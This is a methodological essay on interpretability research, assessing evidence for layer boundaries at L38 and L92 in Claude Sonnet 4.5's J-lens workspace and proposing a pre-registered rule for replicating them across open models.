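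An average share of 0.5 could mean that most trials are near 0.5 or that the trials are split between values near 0 and near 1, so the paper also reports individual trials at the most ambiguous blend. In early layers, most trials had a share near 0.5. About halfway through the model, the share in the J-space part of the activation was near 0 or 1 in most trials, but the share in the rest of the activation was still near 0.5 in many. By the middle of the workspace, the trials had split into two groups in both parts.

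The main measurement uses only activations, so a flaw in the J-lens can't have produced the switch. This makes the experiment much stronger support for the early boundary than another statistic of the lens. But the experiment doesn't intervene on the layers themselves, so it shows that Claude resolves an ambiguous country at around this depth, not that the layers before and after L38 have separate functions. It also tested only blends of countries, and no real text produces such inputs.

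The experiment also locates the change less precisely than "from about L38" suggests. An appendix to the paper reports the transition width, the change in $\alpha$ that takes the share from 10 to 90 per cent. A response exactly proportional to the input has a width of 0.8. The width fell steeply over roughly L21 to L42, a range that includes six of the 25 sampled layers, so L38 is closer to the end of the sharpening than to its start.

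A model could produce this pattern without a special layer at L38. Suppose that, once the sharpening begins, each sampled layer doubles the log-odds of whichever country is ahead. The transition width would then shrink from 0.80 to 0.50, 0.27, 0.14 and 0.07. On a plot, the earlier layers would show a gradual slope and the later ones a sharp switch, even though each layer had applied the same doubling. The sharpening would still have to start somewhere, because the width stays large in the early layers, but it would start nearer L21.

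The authors seem to have fixed L38 before they ran the experiment. They introduce the experiment as a test of whether the start of the workspace, which they had already identified from the lens, lines up with ignition, and they added it to the paper late. But their description doesn't say how close to L38 the switch had to appear, and "lines up" could cover a wide range of layers. If the switch were equally likely to appear at any of the 25 sampled layers, it would land within one sampled layer of L38 about 12 per cent of the time. If the authors would have accepted anything from L21 to L54, a match would occur by chance 36 per cent of the time.

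The experiment does not test the late boundary at L92, because the switch stays about equally sharp from L38 onwards. The same recordings might still allow a test. The formula divides by the distance between the two pure activations, so it discards any change in that distance. If the last layers replace the country with the next word, which is often the same whichever country came before, the distance should shrink after L92 relative to the length of the activations. A team could fix that prediction in advance and check it without using the lens.

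### How much several profiles from one lens count for

Gurnee and colleagues found changes near L38 beyond those in the four layer profiles. The number of J-lens vectors active at once rises from near zero to about 25. Before L38, the next MLP block amplifies J-lens vectors about as much as random directions, but inside the workspace it amplifies them up to ten times as much. The share of neurons whose closest match is a J-lens vector rather than another neuron's weights rises from roughly 15 per cent to 60–65 per cent.

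The last two measurements include the model's weights, so they aren't simply copies of the lens profiles. But all of them start from the same J-lens vectors, so they could all change wherever those vectors improve. Statisticians have a simple formula for how much such agreement is worth. If $k$ estimates of a boundary are equally precise and the errors of any two have correlation $r$, their average is as precise as that of

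$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

independent estimates. Four profiles with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2.

Nobody has published this correlation for the J-lens, but researchers could estimate it. The lens beats the older lenses even when fit on as few as ten prompts, so a team could divide the thousand prompts into 20 sets of 50, fit a lens to each set, and locate the boundary in every profile. If the boundaries in different profiles move together from one lens to the next, they share much of their error. This method would miss any bias common to all 20 lenses.

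That bias is the subject of Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. They work out which directions survive the averaging over token positions and contexts that produces the lens. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the strength of the lens's response is a product of three quantities:

$$\lVert J_\ell v\rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

The magnitude $a(v)$ is how much a small push along $v$ changes the final residual stream, on average. Lag coherence $\rho_\tau(v)$ is 1 if that effect points the same way at every later position, and falls towards 0 if the effects cancel. Context coherence $\rho_c(v)$ measures the same agreement across contexts. A direction whose effect reverses with every token barely appears in the lens, however strong the effect is at each position. The lens is therefore a low-pass filter that keeps slowly varying content,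 such as a document's topic, and suppresses content that changes from word to word, such as grammar.

The researchers tested the theory on small transformers that had to track three hidden variables changing at different speeds. The lens ranked the variables from slowest to fastest, as the theory predicted, in every training run at the first layer and in all but one at the second. In four open language models, the leading lens directions were more coherent than random ones.

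This matters most for the autocorrelation profile, which Gurnee and colleagues use as a sign of persistent content. Because the lens gives extra weight to such content, it may cause some of the high autocorrelation in the middle layers. But the averaging is the same at every layer, so it doesn't by itself explain why the persistence begins near L38.

The theory also implies that the lens becomes less selective with depth. If one direction grows by 10 per cent per layer and another by 5 per cent, a lens placed 60 layers before the end weights the first about 16 times as heavily as the second. Five layers before the end, the ratio is only 1.3. In such a network the J-lens vectors would crowd into a few directions early on and spread out later, so their effective dimension would rise with depth even though every layer behaved alike. This smooth rise can't explain a sharp one at L38, but it shows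 that the null profile for this statistic should slope upwards. Ostrow and colleagues fitted the lens at only one layer of each language model, so they did not measure how its selectivity changes with depth.

They also propose a family of lenses that pick out faster-changing content by weighting later positions with weights that oscillate from one position to the next. Computing the layer profiles with several of these lenses would show whether the early boundary exists only for slowly changing content.

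Other lenses provide more independent evidence. The tuned lens uses a separate map for each layer, trained to predict the model's output. Up to about L33 in Claude, almost all of its advantage over the logit lens comes from a constant that doesn't depend on the input. That supports the early boundary, since the tuned lens doesn't rely on averaged Jacobians. The logit lens, however, starts to recover useful intermediate concepts only around L62, which the authors attribute to its poorer performance in earlier layers. All three lenses also translate activations into the output vocabulary, so they would all miss early content that can't easily be translated that way.

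### Running the same layers twice

Layer duplication changes the network without using any lens. In the method that David Noel Ng calls RYS, for "repeat your self", the model runs a block of layers twice with no change to the weights. If the block covers layers $i$ to $j-1$, the order becomes

$$0,\dots,j-1,\;\; i,\dots,j-1,\;\; j,\dots,L-1$$

At the join between the two copies of the block, layer $i$ receives the output of layer $j-1$ instead of layer $i-1$. If the model still works, or improves, the layers at the start of the block must be able to use the output of the layers at its end. This makes duplication a useful complement to deleting or swapping layers. *LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026) describes how a model made by duplicating seven layers from the middle of Qwen2-72B reached first place on Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models in 2024.

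*LLM Neuroanatomy II* (Ng, 2026) repeats the search on the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B. Ng first compared the activations for four texts: a factual sentence and a line of poetry, each in English and Chinese. He used the similarity curves to place encoding in layers 0 to 5, reasoning in roughly layers 10 to 50, and decoding from about layer 55. In the reasoning layers, texts with the same content had more similar activations than texts in the same language. Four texts are very few. Ng also subtracted their average at each layer, which forces some pairs to have negative similarity, so the negative values are not additional evidence that the model separates content from language.

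Ng then duplicated contiguous blocks of layers throughout the model and scored each version on 16 mathematics questions and 16 questions about emotions in social situations. Duplicating blocks in the middle tended to raise scores, while duplicating those at either end lowered them. He concludes that the reasoning region almost perfectly matches the layers that improve performance when run twice. Because the scan intervenes on the model, it is better evidence for distinct components than the similarity curves are. But Ng read both sets of boundaries off plots and didn't predict the layer at which the effect of duplication would change. The region where duplication helped was also broader for mathematics than for emotions, so its edges depend on the task.

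His follow-up is a good example of testing a selection on new data. He took 397 promising versions, including some that duplicated several blocks, and scored them again on 120 mathematics questions and 139 emotional scenarios. In the search, the best gain on the two scores combined was 0.240. On the larger sets, no version gained more than 0.129. Some of the drop probably reflects selection, though the new mathematics questions were also a different mix. These four versions gave the best combined gains for their size:

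| Layers run twice | Gain in mathematics | Gain in emotional scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 0.018 | 0.095 |
| 31–33 | 0.021 | 0.097 |
| 30–34 | 0.028 | 0.098 |
| 26–33 | 0.028 | 0.101 |

Ng interprets this as a small circuit around layers 30 to 34 that carries out a complete reasoning operation. The table fits that reading poorly, because a circuit that has to run as a whole should gain little from repeating one of its layers, yet layer 33 alone provides 94 per cent of the largest emotional gain. The small test sets were also unreliable. In an earlier sweep of single layers on the 16 scenarios, no layer had an emotional gain above 0.013, yet layer 33 gained 0.095 on the 139.

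*Layer Duplication in LLMs* (Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar, 2025) reports that duplicating the initial self-attention layers once or twice often improved performance substantially, which complicates the claim that early layers can't run twice. They duplicated only the attention, whereas Ng repeated whole layers, so both results could be right. If so, the early limit on duplication may come from the MLP blocks, and it wouldn't mark a point where the whole layer's function changes.

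### Sliding a band across the boundary

For an intervention to support a boundary, its effect has to change there, and by more than it changes elsewhere. Finding that layers after the boundary matter more than layers before it isn't enough, because a steady trend would give the same result. A shifted-band control compares the proposed boundary with other positions, using bands of equal size. Let $E(i,j)$ be the effect of disturbing layers $i$ to $j$. For bands of $w$ layers, the contrast at a boundary after layer $b$ is

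$$D_w(b) = E(b+1,\,b+w) - E(b-w+1,\,b)$$

The next table shows this contrast for three imaginary 32-layer models and bands of four layers. For simplicity, the effect of a band is the average of its layers' effects, which range from 0 to 1. In the gradual case, each layer's effect is 0 through layer 9, then rises by one seventh at each layer from 10 to 16.

| How the effect changes with depth | After 8 | After 10 | After 12 | After 14 | After 16 |
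|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step after layer 12 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Gradual rise, layers 10 to 16 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Straight ramp, layers 1 to 32 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

In all three models, disturbing layers 13 to 16 has more effect than disturbing layers 9 to 12. Only a comparison with the same contrast at other boundary positions distinguishes the models. A 32-layer model has 25 positions where a boundary has at least four layers on each side. If every position were equally likely to have the largest contrast, a boundary that a team fixed in advance would have it by chance about 4 per cent of the time.

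Bands with the same number of layers can still differ in other ways. Residual stream vectors may have larger norms in later layers, and a disturbance in early layers passes through more of the network before it reaches the output. Researchers should therefore scale the disturbance to the size of the activations, and repeat the test with random directions at each position to measure how much damage any disturbance does there. To support a claim that the bands do different jobs, they also need at least two tasks. If the claim is right, moving the disturbance across the boundary should change which task suffers most, not only the total damage.

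Ng's scan comes close to this design because it includes blocks of equal length at many depths in the model. Sliding a five-layer block along the model would show whether the effect of duplication changes when the block first overlaps the encoding layers. Gurnee and colleagues instead removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, in light, medium and heavy versions that covered different ranges of layers. The heavy version reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero, but the location and size of the range changed together, so the comparison can't show where the important layers begin.

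The test of naming and avoiding a country used two ranges, L38–54 and L75–92, each containing five sampled layers. The matching control for the early boundary would be L17–33, the five sampled layers just before L38. But removing J-lens vectors there would be a poor test, because if the lens can't read those layers, removing its vectors should have little effect even if the workspace starts earlier. A fairer intervention would use directions that don't come from the lens. The experiments on two-step questions used such directions, computed by averaging the activations over prompts that imply the same unstated concept and subtracting the average for all the concepts.

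A five-layer band doesn't fit at the late boundary, because L96 and L100 are the only sampled layers beyond L92. Only Anthropic can sample the layers in between. Even with the existing samples, the company could compare L96–100 with L88–92, then repeat the comparison for earlier pairs of sampled layers. If L92 is a real boundary, disturbing an intermediate result should still change the model's reasoning at L88–92 but not at L96–100, and this contrast should be larger than those between earlier pairs.

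## Testing whether the pattern holds across comparable models

Even if L92 passes that test, the result would concern only one trained network, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the title of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* refers to language models in general. Several researchers have since looked for the three regions in open-weight models, but their results are hard to combine because they used different measurements and had no common standard for what counts as a match.

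### What each comparison isolates

Which models are comparable depends on the claim. If the regions exist because a model has to reason in several steps before it answers, a model too small to reason that way isn't a fair test. Researchers should list the comparable models before they measure anything. Otherwise they can dismiss any model that lacks the boundary as not comparable.

| Models compared | What changes | What a shared boundary suggests |
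|---|---|---|
| Same recipe, new random seed | Starting weights, order of the training text | The boundary isn't an accident of one training run |
| Other sizes in the same family | Depth, width, often the amount of training | The boundary doesn't depend on one size |
| Other families | Training text, tokenizer, many design details | The boundary doesn't depend on one developer's choices |
| A deliberately changed architecture | Ideally a single design feature | The boundary doesn't depend on that feature |

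The cleanest comparison is between models that differ only in their random seed. Outsiders can't retrain Claude, but the smallest Pythia models exist in several such versions. Differences between model families are the hardest to explain. If a boundary appears in Claude but not in Llama, the cause could be the training text, the size or many other details. But if the boundary appears in both, the agreement is more informative than agreement between seeds, because the two models have less else in common.

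The measurement also has to mean the same thing in every model. McCann's separately trained networks held similar information in rotated coordinates, which does no harm here because CKA ignores rotations. Differences of scale can do more damage. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, a study of how language models bring a hidden value into a form they can report, points out that two networks can compute the same function even if one multiplies its residual stream at layer $\ell$ by some positive number $a_\ell$. The J-lens matrix of the rescaled network is

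$$\tilde J_\ell = \frac{a_{L-1}}{a_\ell}\,J_\ell$$

where $L-1$ is the last layer. If the rescaled network doubles its stream from layer 12 onwards, its lens matrix doubles at every earlier layer and stays the same at the later ones. A plot of the matrix's size would then show a step at layer 12, although the two networks give identical answers. CKA and the four profiles that Anthropic used for Claude are immune to this problem, but a boundary drawn from the raw size of the lens would be meaningless.

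### Lining up models of different depth

Researchers usually match layers by relative depth, and some evidence supports this. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations* (2025) compared 24 open models by checking which texts are close neighbours in each layer's activations. Layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 40 of Gemma-2-9B share many neighbours, even though the models come from different companies. These layers are 94 and 95 per cent of the way through their models, which have 32 and 42 layers.

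Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, sampled 16 evenly spaced depths in 23 language models from five families. They tested whether the J-lens vectors of 1,456 common words have the same arrangement in different models. Between families, the CKA score rose steadily from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 at 87 per cent of the depth. It was 0.002 when they shuffled the words. Some of this agreement comes from the trained output matrix rather than the layers. When they kept that matrix but gave the layers random weights, the late score was still 0.57, because the residual stream carries the matrix's geometry back through untrained layers.

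Both studies support relative depth as a rough coordinate, but neither shows that the layers form bands, because layers at matching depths would also resemble each other if every model changed smoothly from input to output. A steady climb shows no jump at 38 per cent, although Murphy and Brostow averaged over 207 pairs of models, which could blur jumps at slightly different depths.

Researchers can instead align models by a functional landmark, a layer where something identifiable happens in each of them. In the experiment with blended countries, for example, the landmark could be the first layer where the model settles on one country. If the workspace always started two layers after this landmark, the boundary could be real even if its relative depth varied from 30 to 50 per cent. The landmark has to come from a measurement that wasn't used to draw the boundary. If a team used the rise in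 kurtosis to draw the boundary, then rescaled every model's depth so that the rise started at 0.38, the workspace would start at 0.38 in every model because of the alignment.

Different boundaries might need to be aligned across models in different ways. Lombardo and colleagues found a last phase with a nearly constant number of layers, so it might make sense to locate a motor boundary by counting back from the output. But every extra option makes chance agreement more likely. Suppose a 32-layer model has a boundary after layer 12, and a team looks for the same boundary in a 64-layer model. The predicted position is after layer 24 by relative depth, after layer 12 counting from the input, and after layer 44 counting back from the output. If the team accepts any boundary within three layers of the predicted position, a randomly placed boundary has a 7 in 63 chance of matching by relative depth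 and a 21 in 63 chance of matching by at least one of the three methods. For three such models, the chance that all of them match is 0.0014 if the team commits to relative depth, and 0.037 if it can pick a different method for each model.

A model with several boundaries allows the same kind of freedom. If a model has four boundaries in random places, at least one will fall within 5 points of a given target about 34 per cent of the time.

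Even the order in which categories become decodable can be hard to compare across models. Bouwens, in *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, trained 128 probes to find where 16 categories of task become decodable in four models. The correlation between the models' rankings was 0.287 when the probes used raw activations and 0.101 when Bouwens rescaled each sample to the same length. With 16 categories, the study was likely to detect only correlations of about 0.65 or more. Bouwens therefore defends sorting the categories into early, middle and late bins, but not ranking them exactly.

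### Agreement by chance and by construction

Suppose one model has a boundary at 38 per cent of its depth, and three more models each have one within 5 points of that. If boundaries were equally likely to fall anywhere, each of the three would have a one in ten chance of landing in that window, and the probability that all three did would be $0.1^3 = 0.001$. This is good evidence against random placement, but random placement was never a plausible explanation. Models can also agree without having a real boundary. If the measured quantity changed in a straight line with depth in all four models, the best split would be at mid-depth in each.

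Smooth curves can also share a best split away from the middle. For example, $y = 1-(1-x)^2$ rises quickly at first and then levels off, and its best split is at 36 per cent. If many models had a profile like this, the rule would put a boundary within 2 points of Claude's L38 in all of them, even though none had a discontinuity.

Models could easily agree on the late boundary by chance, even without a shared curve, because the J-lens turns into a next-token readout near the end of any transformer. Suppose this change is equally likely to happen anywhere in the last 15 per cent of each model. The window from 87 to 97 covers two thirds of that range, so three more models would all match L92 with probability $(2/3)^3$, or about 0.30.

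Blocks in a CKA grid may have a common cause too. *Similarity of neural networks representations* traces them to the size of the layers' updates. Let $X$ be the matrix of activations at one layer and $S$ what the following layers add to it. The matrix of similarities between items, $K = XX^T$, then changes by

$$\Delta K = XS^T + SX^T + SS^T$$

Relative to $K$, the first two terms are of order $\rho = \lVert S\rVert/\lVert X\rVert$ and the last is of order $\rho^2$. If a run of layers adds little to what is already in the stream, all three terms are small and the layers form a block. The derivation is for activations, but a similar argument should apply to J-lens vectors wherever each layer's average Jacobian is close to the identity. A long middle block in every model might therefore mean only that the middle layers of residual networks make small updates.

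A biased similarity measure can manufacture agreement between models as well. Plain CKA includes the comparison of each item with itself, which always gives a perfect match, as *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families* explains. For two unrelated sets of random vectors, with $n$ items and $p$ dimensions, the expected score is roughly

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{p}{n+p}$$

With 1,500 words and 4,500 dimensions, CKA without debiasing gives 0.75 for representations that have nothing in common. The debiased version, which Murphy and Brostow used, gives about zero.

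Related models aren't independent samples, so counting each one separately overstates the evidence. Suppose a team tests twelve models, four from each of three families, and the boundary positions within a family have a correlation of 0.8. The twelve provide about as much evidence as $12/(1+3\times 0.8)$, or about 3.5, independent models. That figure is probably still too high, because different developers train on much of the same web text. Counting pairs of models overstates the evidence further, because the same model appears in many pairs. Each of Murphy and Brostow's models appears in 18 of the 207 pairs on average.

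### The other Claude models and the plots Hoel cites

Anthropic's evidence from its other models is thin. Removing J-lens vectors from L38–54 made the self-descriptions of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 more mechanical, as it did in Sonnet 4.5. This suggests that relative depth carries over roughly within the Claude family, but it doesn't show that any of the three models has a boundary at L38. Hoel complains in The Intrinsic Perspective that Anthropic shows the sharp three-part grid only for Sonnet 4.5 and covers the models with gradual transitions and sub-blocks in a single sentence.

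Hoel then reproduces a set of CKA plots of open models, made by someone at Prime Intellect, an AI company, and sees no sharp three-part structure. Some plots have no clear blocks and others have too many. He uses this result in what he calls a substitution argument. Many of these models can reason in several steps, and in many conversations a user couldn't tell them from Sonnet 4.5. Hoel thinks a theory has a problem if it attributes a global workspace to Claude but denies one to models that behave almost identically.

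He cautions that the analysis behind the plots isn't his, is early, and isn't an exact replication, although it seems to use Anthropic's code. He adds that Anthropic hasn't published enough detail for anyone to replicate the figure exactly.

*Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* is a separate analysis of Inkling, an open model with about 950 billion parameters and 66 layers, and its methods differ from Anthropic's. The lens covers every layer, while Anthropic plotted 25. It averages over 250 Wikipedia passages, while Anthropic used a thousand prompts that resemble pretraining text. It also uses a compressed copy of the weights. The analysis is more careful than Anthropic's in two respects. An algorithm places the boundaries between blocks, and lenses fitted to separate halves of the passages agree almost perfectly, with a median CKA of 0.997 at the same layer. The release notes don't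 include the number of blocks the algorithm found.

The number of layers plotted could explain some of the contrast with Claude, because plotting fewer makes blocks look sharper. Anyone with the open lenses could check this by plotting only 25 evenly spaced layers of each model. If sharp blocks then appear, Claude and the open models are more alike than Hoel suggests, but if the plots stay smooth, his objection becomes much stronger.

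Hoel's argument also depends on the open models being comparable with Claude in the respect the claim is about. Similarity in conversation is a reasonable criterion for testing a theory that links the workspace to behaviour, but a poor one for testing a claim about architecture because, as Hoel himself says, only Anthropic knows how Sonnet 4.5 is built. One comparable model without the regions would refute the claim that all such transformers have them, but not the claim that Sonnet 4.5 has them.

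### Three studies of one Qwen model

Nanda describes a replication with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia in his contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). They fitted a lens to Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 64 layers, using 25 prompts and the next-to-last layer as the target. Nanda reports that the core claims replicated, by which he means that the model keeps intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the J-lens can read some of it. Those claims don't include the three regions.

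He tested the regions only by looking at a CKA grid, where he saw squares somewhat like Claude's but less clean. The workspace looked to him like two or three overlapping bands, which makes four or five bands in total. His list of replicated experiments doesn't include the layer profiles behind L38 and L92 or the blended countries. He also says some of the paper's detailed claims about the structure of the J-space may not generalise between models.

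Finding five bands in Qwen could count for or against the three-region pattern. If the middle three are sub-blocks of a single workspace, Qwen has three regions like Claude. Anthropic's remark that some models have sub-blocks allows this reading, but it would allow almost any grid with squares in it. Testing the claim requires a rule, set in advance, for when two bands count as one. For example, they could count as one if they resemble each other more than either resembles the band on its other side.

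Two other studies use the same model. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* places the start of the band at layer 24. Mazaheri averages over a workspace band from layer 24 to layer 59, taken from an earlier survey and described as depth-verified. In a 64-layer model, those edges are 38 and 92 per cent of the way through, the same percentages as in Claude. The match would be a striking replication if someone had located both edges from Qwen's own activations without knowing Claude's percentages, but not if someone had simply applied those percentages to 64 layers. Either way, three studies of Qwen3.6-27B are evidence about only one model, and it is an unusual one because only every fourth layer has standard attention, while the other 48 use a mechanism called a gated delta net.

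Mazaheri's own experiments locate a narrower window. The model reads a passage and must use an unstated property of it, such as its language, to look up an answer in a table. Mazaheri copied activations from a run with a different language into the position where the model answers, one layer at a time, and used the lens a few layers later to check for the new language. Copying at layer 39 had at least 17 times as much effect as copying anywhere below the window. Copying at layer 33 or below produced no specific change in the model's answers, while copying at layer 36 produced a detectable one. In a control task that used the same passage but didn't require the language, the effect was far less concentrated (about 4 times instead of 30), so the position of the lens can't fully explain the result.

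The window falls at the same relative depth in a 62-layer model from another family. This is probably the best evidence so far that different models do similar work at similar relative depths, because it comes from interventions. But the window's lower edge is a different boundary from the start of Claude's workspace. Layer 36 is 56 per cent of the way through Qwen, and none of the twelve components that Mazaheri tested between layers 24 and 33 transported the language. With only one further model, a match to within 5 percentage points would happen by chance one time in ten.

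Mazaheri ran a different test on Qwen3.6, Gemma 4, Llama 3.1 and another open model, phi-4. It compared how highly a concept ranks in the lens when the model has to work it out with how highly it ranks when the prompt supplies a value to use instead. In all four models, the concept ranked higher when the model had to work it out. This usefully replicates the link between the J-space and flexible reasoning, but it measures the size of an effect and doesn't locate a boundary.

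Positions also depend heavily on the choice of readout. In Qwen3.6, Mazaheri finds that the effect of needing a concept peaks at layer 26 when the concept's rank in the vocabulary is measured as a percentile, and at layer 41 when it is measured on a logarithmic scale. The percentile hardly distinguishes rank 1 from rank 25, so it flattens out where the concept is clearest. The two peaks are 15 layers apart, or 23 per cent of the model's depth, so two teams could study the same model with the same lens and disagree by more than four times a 5-point tolerance.

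*An exploration of the J-lens* finds three blocks of layers in Gemma-4-31B, with the first boundary at layer 25, but the blocks themselves depend on a choice made after seeing the data. An earlier version of the grid looked clearly wrong to the author. It left out the gain, a set of multipliers that the model applies to the residual stream just before the output matrix. Gemma shrinks some dimensions about thirtyfold at this step, so large movements in them barely affect the output. Including the gain produced the three blocks, and so did dropping the eight most extreme dimensions. There are good reasons to include the gain, and open-model plots that omit it could lose their blocks for the same reason. Still, the author seems to have looked for a fault because the grid didn't resemble Anthropic's, and would have had less reason to look if the first attempt had produced three blocks.

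### Looped transformers

A looped transformer runs the same layers more than once, so the steps of its computation don't each have their own weights. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* examined two such models. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, for 192 steps. Huginn-0125 runs two opening layers once, a core of four layers 16 times, and two closing layers once, for 68 steps.

The researchers measured how many J-lens concepts are active at each step. If the regions followed relative depth, each model should have had one long band in the middle. Instead, Ouro had four bands, one for each loop, and Huginn had a plateau throughout the recurrent part, followed by a single step into the closing layers.

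The way the models were trained may explain these results. Ouro's developers trained it to have a usable prediction of the next token at the end of every loop, so it has to turn its intermediate results into output four times. Each loop passes information to the next in this output-like form. The researchers followed the concept "Italy", which the model had to infer from a riddle about a boot-shaped country. A linear map carried the concept from the middle of a loop to the end of that loop, but not to the middle of the next. Huginn's developers trained only the final output, and Huginn has only one late step. A late boundary may therefore appear wherever a model is trained to make a prediction, whatever the relative depth. If so, the position of the trained output is a better guide to the motor region than any percentage of depth.

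The choice of lens also contributed to the four bands. A lens aimed at Ouro's final output reads punctuation throughout the first three loops, so a team using the original method would have concluded that those loops contain no workspace. The researchers fitted a separate lens to the end of each loop and found meaningful content from the second loop onwards. But any J-lens becomes a next-token readout close to its target, so using four targets helps to produce four late transitions. Huginn provides a partial check. The researchers aimed a lens at the end of every recurrence and still found a plateau rather than 16 bands, but each recurrence has only four layers, which leaves little room for a band.

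The original claim included no prediction about loops, so one could describe Ouro either as four replications of the workspace or as a counterexample to the three regions. These models also don't isolate the effect of recurrence, because they differ from each other and from Qwen in size, training and how much of the network repeats. Testing how looping affects the boundaries would require training two models on the same text, one with loops and one without, and keeping them otherwise identical.

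### A missing pattern or a failed measurement

When a study doesn't find the regions, they may be absent, or the study may have been unable to detect them. A common reason for not finding them is that the model can't do the task. Nanda's attempts to replicate the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed. He attributes this to possible mistakes or to Qwen being a weaker model. If a model can't work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, it may have no internal representation of the intermediate results, 21 and 42. A task can also be too easy. In Nanda's two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. He suspects that pairs such as France and Paris were so closely related that the model didn't need two steps.

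A missing workspace in a very small model is weak evidence against the pattern, because the lens can also fail. *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens does better than the J-lens at almost every layer of GPT-2 small and medium. *JLence*, a reproduction on four models with up to 9 billion parameters, reports a similar result for Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the logit lens matched or beat the J-lens in the middle layers. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the J-lens was ahead, agreeing with the model's own top prediction 11 per cent of the time at layer 19, compared with 3 per cent for the logit lens. The result for Haiku 4.5 is also weak evidence, because the model became incoherent before its style changed and the intervention may have been too strong for it.

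A profile can also replicate even if the function doesn't. *JLence* found the three-zone curve of next-token agreement in its models, most clearly in Gemma-2-9b, where agreement starts near zero, rises slowly, then climbs to 100 per cent. The final 100 per cent is guaranteed, because the lens at the final layer is the model's own output. The author read the zones off the plot and put layers 19 to 26 of 42 in the workspace, but swapped concepts over layers 14 to 29.

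Then came a functional test on the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The author removed 40 J-space directions from layers 15 to 32, and in a control removed the same number of random directions:

| Directions removed | Fall in multi-step reasoning | Fall in automatic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| J-space | 35.6% | 17.4% |
| Random | 31.8% | 42.9% |

Anthropic's account predicts that removing the J-space will damage reasoning much more than the control does. Here it did barely more damage than the control, and the author concludes that the J-space isn't selective in models of this size. However, removing J-space directions did spare the automatic tasks, which fits Anthropic's account better. The author suspects that selectivity appears only in larger models. That may be right, but size isn't the only difference between the two experiments. This ablation removed one fixed set of directions,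 whereas Anthropic removed whichever J-lens vectors were most active at each position.

Researchers tend to blame the lens only when a model fails to show the expected pattern. Yet if a poor lens can hide a workspace in GPT-2, it could also make Claude's early layers look empty and so create the boundary at L38. Researchers should therefore check the measurement on every model before obtaining the main result. Mazaheri checked the candidate models' tokenizers and lenses in this way and dropped two models that failed.

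### A rule for replication

Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* offers ready-made lenses for open models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families, so a larger test is affordable. None of the studies above placed both boundaries by a fixed rule and then checked them without the lens. Suppose the claim is that transformers capable of two-step reasoning have three regions, divided at about 38 and 92 per cent of their depth. A team could commit to the following rule before measuring anything:

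1. Choose two sizes of model from each of four families, leaving out any model that helped to shape the claim or the method. List replacements in order. Each family counts once, and passes only if both of its models pass.
2. Screen every model. It must answer at least 80 per cent of the two-step questions correctly without written reasoning. The J-lens must recover the intermediate concepts better than the logit lens does, and lenses from separate halves of the prompts must place the boundaries within 2 points of each other. A model that fails is untested, and the next replacement takes its place.
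3. Use the same prompts and every layer of each model, compute debiased CKA with the gain included, and let one algorithm return any number of boundaries, including none. State beforehand when neighbouring bands count as one.
4. Pass a model only if exactly two boundaries remain, at 33–43 and 87–97 per cent, and a step fits better than a smooth curve at both.
5. Require support without the lens. The model must settle on one of two blended countries within the first window, and a shifted-band test with directions from another source must give its largest contrast within the second.
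6. Call the pattern replicated if at least three of the four families pass.

The numbers are open to argument, but the team has to settle them first. If the early boundary fell at random and the two models in a family always agreed, at least three of four families would match its position with probability

$$4(0.1)^3(0.9) + (0.1)^4 = 0.0037$$

For a late boundary that the lens creates somewhere in the last 15 per cent, the corresponding probability is 0.59. Matching positions would therefore be almost worthless as evidence for L92, so the rule also requires an intervention that doesn't use the lens. The team should also run the first four steps on simulated smooth profiles, and tighten the steps if more than about 5 per cent of the profiles pass.

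The team should decide in advance how to describe other outcomes too. If every family has three regions in the right order but at different depths, only the order has replicated. If two or more families pass the screening but show no boundaries or five boundaries, the claim about transformers has failed, and the three regions remain a claim about Claude Sonnet 4.5. If too few models pass the screening to fill four families, the team has tested only its measurement methods and should report no conclusion about the regions.
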